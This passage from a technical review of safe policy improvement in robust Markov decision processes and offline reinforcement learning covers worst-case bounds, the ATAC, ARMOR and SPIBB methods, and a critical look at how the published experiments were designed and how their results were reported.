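The third step is an ordinary robust evaluation of one policy. The result is a valid lower bound because replacing each advantage with a(s) and letting nature choose the occupancy separately can only lower the sum. In the mail-order example, the baseline's value is between 15 and 22.5 for an active customer and between 0 and 15 for a lapsed one. From these ranges alone, the gap could be as large as 22.5, so a(active) is −1.5. Heavy contact produces at most 3 discounted active months, so the bound is −4.5. This is better than −7.5 but still too low to approve the policy, even though it is safe. Bounding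 the gap between two values directly, as above, is worthwhile when an action moves customers between only a few states.

### Exact answers for small models

The separate bounds are exact once nature's shared uncertain choices are fixed, because the two policies have no other uncertain choices in common. An exact method therefore only has to search over the shared choices. If neither policy can return to a shared choice, some worst model lies at a corner of the set, and the analyst can try every combination of corners. With 20 shared choices of two outcomes each, this takes about a million pairs of robust evaluations.

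When a policy can return to a shared choice, the worst model may lie between the corners of the uncertainty set, and its probabilities may be irrational. Branch-and-bound then splits the set into pieces and bounds the difference on each one. It discards a piece once the bound is good enough and otherwise splits it further.

In the earlier task that may need several attempts, an attempt fails with an unknown probability x between 0 and 1. The baseline returns (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and the candidate 1 − x. Suppose the analyst wants to show that the candidate never falls short by more than 0.1. Both returns fall as x rises, so on any interval the shortfall is at most the baseline's return at the left end minus the candidate's return at the right end. Between 0.5 and 0.75 this gives 0.571 − 0.250 = 0.321, which is too high. Halving every interval that fails eventually produces 34 intervals that all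 pass, the narrowest of them 1/64 wide. Together they prove the claim. (The true maximum is about 0.072.)

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of shared choices, and also grows as the threshold approaches the true maximum. If the threshold equals the maximum, the splitting may never end. This is a problem for safety checks, because a policy that ties with the baseline under its worst model has a guaranteed improvement of exactly 0. Bounds from the identity can reach 0 exactly, as in the mail-order example, so they combine well with splitting.

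A general-purpose solver can do the splitting. It treats ξ, v and v_B as unknowns and minimizes the difference between the two returns, subject to both value equations. These equations multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values, so the problem is bilinear. The solver places linear bounds on each product, solves the resulting linear program for a lower bound, and splits the ranges of the unknowns to tighten it. A problem with 1,000 states and ten possible next states per action can have up to 20,000 such products. These solvers also accept tiny violations of the equations, so a reported bound of 0 doesn't count as a proof without a small safety margin.

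Solvers for real arithmetic avoid rounding, so if one finds that no model in the set makes the candidate fall short by more than t, that result is an exact proof. The standard complete method can take time doubly exponential in the number of unknowns. The theorem solver that needed six hours for a single state-action pair in Gridworld was working on a different problem, but its slowness suggests that exact arithmetic is practical only for very small models.

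### Searching for a bad model

The easiest way to look for a bad model is to draw models at random from Ξ and evaluate both policies under each. If 1,000 draws produce no loss, the analyst can be 95% confident that the candidate loses under fewer than 0.3% of models, as weighted by the sampling distribution. The true model may still be one of those. With 20 uncertain probabilities between 0 and 1, a uniform draw has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of landing within 0.1 of a given corner in all 20.

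Gradient descent on ξ is more efficient. The derivative of the improvement with respect to ξ(s′ | s, a) is

γ / (1 − γ) × [ u(s, a) v(s′) − u_B(s, a) v_B(s′) ]

where u(s, a) and u_B(s, a) are the shares of discounted time in which each policy takes action a in state s. The analyst moves the probabilities in the direction that lowers the improvement, projects them back into Ξ, and repeats. In the example with several attempts, this finds the interior worst case from either extreme.

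The search can also stop too early, for example on the six-literal formula in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose the search has reached the model in which b is true, c is false, and nature names a as false but makes the literal a count as true in the first clause. The shortfall there is 5/3, and no small change to a single probability increases it. A search that follows the gradient therefore stops, although another model has a shortfall of 2. Restarting from other points helps with a formula this small, but the hardness proof makes it unlikely that restarting always will.

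The same preprint contains a practical pipeline that relies on sampling. Engelen, Junges, Pérez and Suilen tested it on a drone flying through obstacles and on the cooling of a data centre, each with two unknown parameters. They divide each parameter's range into ten parts, giving 100 cells, and compute the best policy for the middle of each cell. They then evaluate every policy on every cell, group policies with similar results by K-means clustering, and keep one policy per group to form a portfolio. They draw 1,000 models, assume that the planner uses the best policy from the portfolio, and report the largest regret relative to the best policy for each model.

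In the data-centre problem, which has 330 states, this regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. Construction took about 46 minutes on a laptop. For the largest drone problem, with 1,813 states, the regret fell from 0.126 to 0.017 and then 0.003.

Engelen, Junges, Pérez and Suilen caution that sampling understates the true regret, and their results on the data-centre problem show this happening even with two parameters. Clustering has no random element when the portfolio contains one policy, so their three runs with that setting should have selected the same policy and differed only in the sampled models. The largest regrets were 13.40, 14.65 and 14.77, so one sample of 1,000 models missed at least 9% of the worst-case regret.

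They also warn that their cell-by-cell scores are not certificates. Each score compares a policy's worst return in a cell with the best possible return at the cell's midpoint, and the best possible return may be higher elsewhere in the cell. With a fixed baseline, however, the analyst could get a certificate by subtracting the baseline's best return in each cell from the candidate's worst return in the same cell and taking the smallest result. This is one round of branch-and-bound, and it is practical because there are only two unknown parameters.

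### Large problems and relative pessimism

The analyst can also improve a candidate policy by repeatedly finding a model under which it compares badly with the baseline and changing the policy to do better under that model. Two offline reinforcement learning systems, from 2022 and 2023, do this with neural networks for problems with too many states to list. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of records to learn policies, without trying the policies out.

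Cheng and colleagues call the principle relative pessimism. Their system, ATAC, trains a policy and a critic, a network f(s, a) that estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the candidate afterwards. The baseline is the policy that generated the records. This allows them to use a mirror image of the identity, which weights states by the baseline's occupancy and uses the candidate's values:

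ρ(π) − ρ(π_B) = average of [ Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

Here Q is the true function that f estimates, and the average runs over the states s and actions a that the baseline produces, which is what the records contain. Training pushes the critic to make

average of [ f(s, π(s)) − f(s, a) ] + β × (squared error of f in the value equation)

as small as possible, while the policy tries to make the first term large. The setting β ≥ 0 determines how closely the critic must fit the recorded rewards and transitions.

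The safety proof assumes that the critic can represent Q. The squared error of Q is 0, so the critic's minimum, and therefore the first term, is at most 1 − γ times the true improvement. The baseline scores 0 against any critic, so a policy that maximizes this lower bound scores at least 0 and is safe for every β. With β = 0, however, the method learns nothing from rewards and only imitates the baseline.

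This version of the proof assumes unlimited data. With N records, the policy may perform worse than the baseline by an amount that shrinks as N grows, plus an error from imperfect training. The policy class must also contain the baseline. The theorem applies to a random mixture of all the policies produced during training, but Cheng and colleagues evaluate single policies in their experiments. They acknowledge that Adam, the training method they use, lacks the formal guarantee the proof requires when it is applied to neural networks.

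The researchers tested ATAC on D4RL, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, and chose β for each dataset by trying policies in the simulator. On one dataset for a hopping robot, ATAC beat the baseline for values of β from 0.01 to 10. But on eight datasets of robotic hand movements, recorded from people or from policies that imitate them, it never improved on the policy that produced the data, even with a well-chosen β. In a pen-handling task, the recorded behaviour had a normalized score of 207.8, while ATAC's final policy scored 53.1. The researchers suspect that their policy class did not contain the baseline. A firm would have no simulator to detect such a failure.

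### ARMOR and arbitrary reference policies

The baseline may not be the policy that generated the records, as when a robot's records come from other tasks. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends relative pessimism to any reference policy. Its method, ARMOR, uses the same objective as the 2016 paper but a different set of models. The set contains every model in a chosen class whose fit to the records is within α of the best fit. Unlike Ξ, this set needn't be rectangular, and its models can include unknown rewards.

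Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the effect with five cells in a row. The process starts in the middle, and the leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost a reward of 1. All the records come from a policy that goes left, while the reference policy goes right. An ordinary pessimistic method goes left because nothing in the records supports going right. ARMOR's objective includes models in which the reference policy reaches the reward of 1, and a candidate that went left would do worse than the reference policy in those models. A candidate can rule this out only by copying the reference policy where there are no records.

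The safety theorem assumes that the model class contains the true model, that the policy class contains the reference policy, and that α is at least an unspecified constant times log(|M|/δ), where |M| is the number of models in the class. The exact solution is then safe with probability at least 1 − δ. A second theorem bounds the loss against any other policy by two error terms, one for that policy and one for the reference policy. Its proof follows the same steps as the proof of Petrik and colleagues' performance bound.

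Running the optimization again on the same records, with the first solution as the new reference, can't produce a further guaranteed improvement. If some policy were guaranteed to improve on the first solution, its guaranteed improvement over the original reference would be larger than the first solution's, which was already the largest possible.

The neural version replaces the limit on fit with a penalty and trains three kinds of network: the model, the critics and the policy. Each round adjusts the model and the critics to make the candidate look as bad as possible relative to the reference, with penalties for contradicting the records or the value equation. It then adjusts the policy in the opposite direction, using a step 1,000 times smaller so the other networks can adjust. New training states come from simulating both policies in the current model.

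Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this version on 14 D4RL datasets with a near-expert reference policy that often took actions missing from the data. ARMOR did better than the reference on five datasets and no worse on the other nine. Here "no worse" means only that the confidence intervals overlapped, so wide intervals could hide a moderate loss. The learned policy also had a favourable starting point, because it added a correction to the reference's action.

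The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the trained system because training only approximates the inner minimum. According to the paper, the safety property would fail if the adversary were too weak. A model found by gradient descent gives only an upper bound on the guaranteed improvement, so a weak adversary can make an unsafe policy look safe. The hardness results rule out an efficient adversary that always finds the minimum, unless P = NP. The firm would still need a separate lower bound before relying on the policy, and the methods above don't provide a useful one for a neural model with millions of parameters.

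*Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies relative pessimism to policies whose actions are solutions of optimization problems. Like ATAC, it compares these policies with the policy that generated the records.

### Accepting, mixing or collecting data

For a problem with a manageable number of states, the analyst can combine these methods as follows.

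1. Run the approximate algorithm, and perhaps the ordinary robust MDP, to obtain candidates.
2. Search the full set Ξ for a model under which the candidate loses, using gradient descent from several starting points.
3. If the search finds no loss, compute the separate bounds and the bound from the identity, and take the larger. If it is below 0, split the shared choices.
4. Accept the candidate if the lower bound reaches 0.
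5. Otherwise, return to the baseline in some states, limit the new policy to some customers, or collect more data.

The analyst can make an unsafe candidate safe by keeping its action only in states where the action's advantage is at least 0 under every model in Ξ, and using the baseline's action everywhere else. Every advantage of the combined policy is then at least 0, so by the identity it is safe. In the earlier example of heavy contact for one month, the worst advantage is 0.6 when the error bound is 0.1 and −3 when it is 1.0, so the firm would keep heavy contact only in the first case.

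This rule can discard actions that help only in combination with others. Suppose an action has a reward of −1 but leads to a state where the candidate receives 5 and the baseline receives nothing. The action's advantage is −1 because it is calculated as if the baseline took over afterwards. The analyst should therefore test the whole candidate before evaluating its actions separately.

If the firm applies the new policy to a randomly chosen tenth of customers, the improvement is divided by ten under every model. A guaranteed improvement of −2 becomes −0.2, so the firm limits its possible loss but still has no safety guarantee. The trial also gives it records of the new actions.

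To decide where to collect data, the analyst can set the error bound for one state-action pair at a time to 0, recompute the lower bound, and test the pairs for which it rises most. If the firm repeats the whole procedure after each new batch of data, it should divide the permitted risk δ among the rounds, for instance δ/2 for the first and δ/4 for the second. Dividing δ this way requires few additional records in the early rounds.

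## What the experiments show

The approximate algorithm is guaranteed to be safe only if the baseline's transitions are known exactly, so experiments have to justify using it elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues ran it on two simulated problems and got encouraging results. Later researchers tested other methods from the same paper thousands of times, but the later comparisons discussed below all leave out the approximate algorithm.

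### The grid problem

The first problem is a simplified model of customers using a website. It has 36 states in a grid, with 12 columns for the stage of the visit and 3 rows for factors such as the customer's overall satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column. From left to right, the rewards are −1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3, 3, 4 and 5, so a customer who moves one column at a time crosses a stretch of negative rewards before reaching the highest ones.

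The four actions are left, right, up and down. A move left or right fails with probability 0.9 in the first row, 0.2 in the second and 0.3 in the third, and a failed move sends the customer to a random column. Moving up or down always leads to a random column but controls the row. A customer in the unreliable first row can leave it for certain by moving up, whereas moving left or right changes the row only 35% of the time.

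The baseline is the best policy when the row can't be observed. It never moves up to reach a more reliable row, so it can be improved.

Petrik and colleagues compared four methods: the optimal policy for the nominal model, the accept-or-reject method based on a robust MDP, the approximate algorithm, and a reward penalty. The reward penalty keeps the estimated transitions and lowers each reward in proportion to its error bound:

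r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) − γR_max / (1 − γ) × e(s, a)

The analyst then solves an ordinary MDP with these rewards. A policy's return in this adjusted model is never higher than its worst-case return over Ξ, so the policy is safe if its adjusted return exceeds the baseline's best return. But the penalty can be far too large. For the mail-order firm, an error bound of 0.1 lowers the monthly profit from heavy contact by 3.6, from 9 to 5.4. An active customer is then worth 13.5 in the adjusted model, although the actual worst-case value is 21.43.

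Petrik and colleagues plotted each method's average improvement over the baseline for up to 3,000 sampled transitions. They report that the approximate algorithm did significantly better than the other methods when samples were few. The nominal model's optimal policy could be much worse than the baseline, and the reward-penalty method could be extremely conservative.

They also conclude that the algorithm "reliably computes policies that are safe", but the plot shows means of 40 runs, and the mean can be positive even if some runs ended below the baseline. Forty runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If one run in 20 fell below the baseline, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no such run in 40.

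The samples in the grid experiments came from a uniformly random policy, so the experiments also don't test the argument that a firm has plenty of data on its baseline.

### Which error bound did the grid experiment use?

The published error formula seems too loose to have produced these results, based on a calculation made for this report. The grid has 36 × 4 = 144 state-action pairs, so 3,000 samples give about 21 per pair if they are spread evenly. With δ = 0.05, the error bound is then about 1.8, and the largest possible error is 2. Below about 2,400 samples, the bound for an average pair exceeds 2, so it doesn't rule anything out.

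When the bound for an alternative action excludes nothing, nature can send the customer to the worst state in the grid. Since the reward doesn't depend on the action, the alternative can't look better than the baseline's action, so the algorithm keeps the baseline. With a bound of 1.8, nature can still move 90% of the probability to the worst state, so a switch is very unlikely. The algorithm should therefore have returned the baseline almost everywhere, with an improvement near 0. Uneven sampling would give some state-action pairs tighter bounds, but a bound of 1 requires about 66 records, three times the average per pair at 3,000 samples.

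Petrik and colleagues could have used a tighter bound in several ways.

| Change to the calculation | Error bound at 3,000 samples |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Set δ = 1, which gives no confidence at all | 1.7 |
| List the 12 possible next states for up and down | 1.25 for those actions |
| Also pool records from all columns in a row | 0.33 for those actions |
| Read the axis as samples per state-action pair | 0.15 |

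The last reading is hard to reconcile with the poor results for the nominal model, which would be quite accurate with hundreds of records per pair. The paper doesn't mention pooling in the grid problem. For the bounds, it cites an appendix section that instead contains a lemma about value functions, probably because of a labelling error. The error function used for the plot is therefore unclear, and the results don't show that a set with 95% confidence allows useful improvements at these sample sizes.

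### Trading energy with a battery

In the second problem, a battery operator observes the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current energy price, and decides how much energy to buy or sell. The reward is the profit minus the cost of wear on the battery, and the discount factor is 0.9999. Only the price movements are uncertain, so the analyst estimates transitions among 10 price levels instead of a separate distribution for each of 1,000 state-action pairs.

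The July 2016 preprint by Petrik and colleagues describes the baseline as the solution of a simpler problem in which the 10 price levels are merged into 3. Low prices occur more often than high ones, so the estimates are least certain at high prices. The error formula is much more useful here than in the grid. It gives a bound of about 0.5 for each price level after 1,000 samples and 0.2 after 5,500 if the data are evenly spread.

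The approximate algorithm had the best average in most cases, and the robust MDP did about as well as the nominal model. The plot's axis is labelled in percent but runs only from −0.20 to 0.15, and it is unclear from the text whether the values are percentages or fractions. The largest average gain was at most about 0.15% if they are percentages, or about 15% if they are fractions. Each average comes from only five runs, and a failure that occurs in one run out of 20 has a 77% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

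Where prices have few records, the algorithm favours the baseline, even though those records are equally informative about every action. This is sensible if the baseline is good, and it probably is, because it solves a coarser version of the same problem. The result therefore supports caution about leaving a good baseline, but it provides little evidence about whether it is safe in general to treat the baseline's transitions as known.

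Neither experiment computes the exact optimum of the robust objective, so the gap between that optimum and the approximate algorithm's result is unknown. The only exact comparison in the paper is the two-state example, where the algorithm finds the optimum. A problem with a few shared uncertain choices would have been small enough to solve exactly and could have included cases where the algorithm fails.

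### Why later benchmarks left the algorithm out

Laroche and colleagues discuss the approximate algorithm in their work on SPIBB, but they don't run it, for three reasons:

1. Their baselines take every action with some probability, which reduces the algorithm to solving the nominal model.
2. They consider it too complex to check how often it is safe, except on simple tasks.
3. It needs the separate-bounds test to keep a safety guarantee, and no policy passed.

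The first reason is enough to exclude the approximate algorithm from Laroche and colleagues' benchmark, but the other two are weaker. The algorithm solves one robust MDP, and they ran an ordinary robust MDP there. They also reported results for the robust MDP and the reward penalty, even though both failed the test. With deterministic baselines, they could have run the approximate algorithm and reported its results too.

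Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, compare nine methods but omit the approximate algorithm. They also omit the robust MDP because it was uncompetitive in earlier benchmarks. They describe the reward penalty as the approximation that Petrik and colleagues derived because the exact problem is NP-hard. But the penalty is a side method in an appendix of the 2016 paper, so its results are not results for the main proposal.

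| Benchmark | Test problems | Repetitions | Methods from the 2016 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrik and colleagues | grid, battery | 40 and 5 | all four on the grid, all but the reward penalty on the battery |
| Laroche and colleagues | small grid, random MDPs | 100,000 | nominal model, robust MDP, reward penalty |
| Scholl and colleagues | random MDPs, river task | 10,000 | nominal model, reward penalty |

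More recent work doesn't fill the gap. Engelen and colleagues (2025) compare SPIBB with their own extensions of it, and the 2026 experiments with policy portfolios measure regret against the best policy for each model.

### Robust planning and reward penalties against SPIBB

Laroche and colleagues' first test problem is a grid of 25 cells. The agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The discount factor is 0.95. The baseline policy has a return of 0.4, and the best policy has a return of 0.6. For each method, they report the average return over all runs and the average over the worst 1% of runs. The latter is more informative about safety.

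Without its safety test, the robust MDP did worse than the nominal model. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data, instead of heading for the goal. The approximate algorithm might avoid this failure, at least with a deterministic baseline, but nobody has tested it here.

Laroche and colleagues replaced the 2016 formula for the reward penalty with κ/√N(s, a), where κ is a constant that the user chooses. With κ = 0.003, the penalty tied for the best average. With 0.004 or more, its policies ignored the goal like those of the robust MDP, and with 0.002 or less, they behaved like those of the nominal model. Even at the best setting, some runs on small data sets ended far below the baseline. A variant of SPIBB that can lower but never raise the probability of poorly sampled actions stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs.

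The nominal model failed because the baseline rarely took some actions. Even large data sets contained only one or two records of certain state-action pairs, and the optimiser favoured actions that had turned out well by chance. When Laroche and colleagues collected data with a uniformly random policy instead, the nominal model became safe with 100 trajectories, and the reward penalty no longer improved on it. The choice of data can therefore change how the methods compare, which is another reason for caution about the 2016 grid results.

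Their second test used random MDPs with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states per action. They varied the baseline from nearly random to nearly optimal, and protection mattered more when the baseline was strong. With a weak baseline, the nominal model and the reward penalty did best on average and in the worst runs, while SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. With a strong baseline, the reward penalty still had a good average, but only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues count small losses as safe if they are within the margin their theory allows.

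Later papers report a similar pattern. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) reports that SPIBB and its soft variant were the most reliable methods in earlier benchmarks and tied with the reward penalty for the best average performance. On a task with continuous states, they clearly beat the penalty on both reliability and average performance.

Scholl and colleagues used similar random MDPs and a river task, in which a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. They found that methods that penalise uncertain actions did better on average, while methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs. The result for the worst runs matters more to a manager who wants to protect an existing policy.

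### Good results without useful guarantees

The version that performed well has no safety proof because its reward penalty was far smaller than the formal guarantees require, so these successes don't show that the guarantees work at realistic sample sizes. For the 25-cell grid with δ = 0.05, the 2016 formula gives a penalty of about 134/√N, around 45,000 times the penalty that worked best. Since no return in this grid exceeds 1, an analyst could justify a penalty of about 6.7/√N, but this is still more than 2,000 times the one that worked best.

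SPIBB does have a proven guarantee, but it is also too loose to be useful in these tests. On the random MDPs, Laroche and colleagues let the new policy depart from the baseline for state-action pairs with at least 10 records. At that threshold and δ = 0.05, the main term in their theorem allows a loss of about 236, although returns range only from 0 to 1. Scholl and colleagues found that the safety bounds of the provably safe methods become useful only with huge amounts of data.

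Scholl and colleagues also found an error in the theory of the soft variant. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces SPIBB's fixed threshold with a limit on how far the policy may move from the baseline, and the limit is tighter where there is less data. The proof assumes that the expected error bound at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current one. But if an action leads to n states with equal probability, and those states can't be reached in any other way, each gets about 1/n of the records, so its error bound is about √n times as large. With two next states, the assumption fails when γ is above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues add a constraint that restores a safety proof, but the version that performed best of all the SPIBB methods in their experiments has no such proof.

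The results also depend on settings that the researchers tuned in the simulated environment, which a firm can't do. The best κ for the reward penalty was 0.003 on the 25-cell grid, 0.05 on Scholl and colleagues' random MDPs and 2 on the river task. Their best SPIBB thresholds were 10 records on the random MDPs and 7 on the river task. One likely reason κ varied more is that it has to match the scale of the rewards, while a number of records doesn't. A firm can therefore carry over a SPIBB threshold from earlier work with more confidence than a reward penalty.
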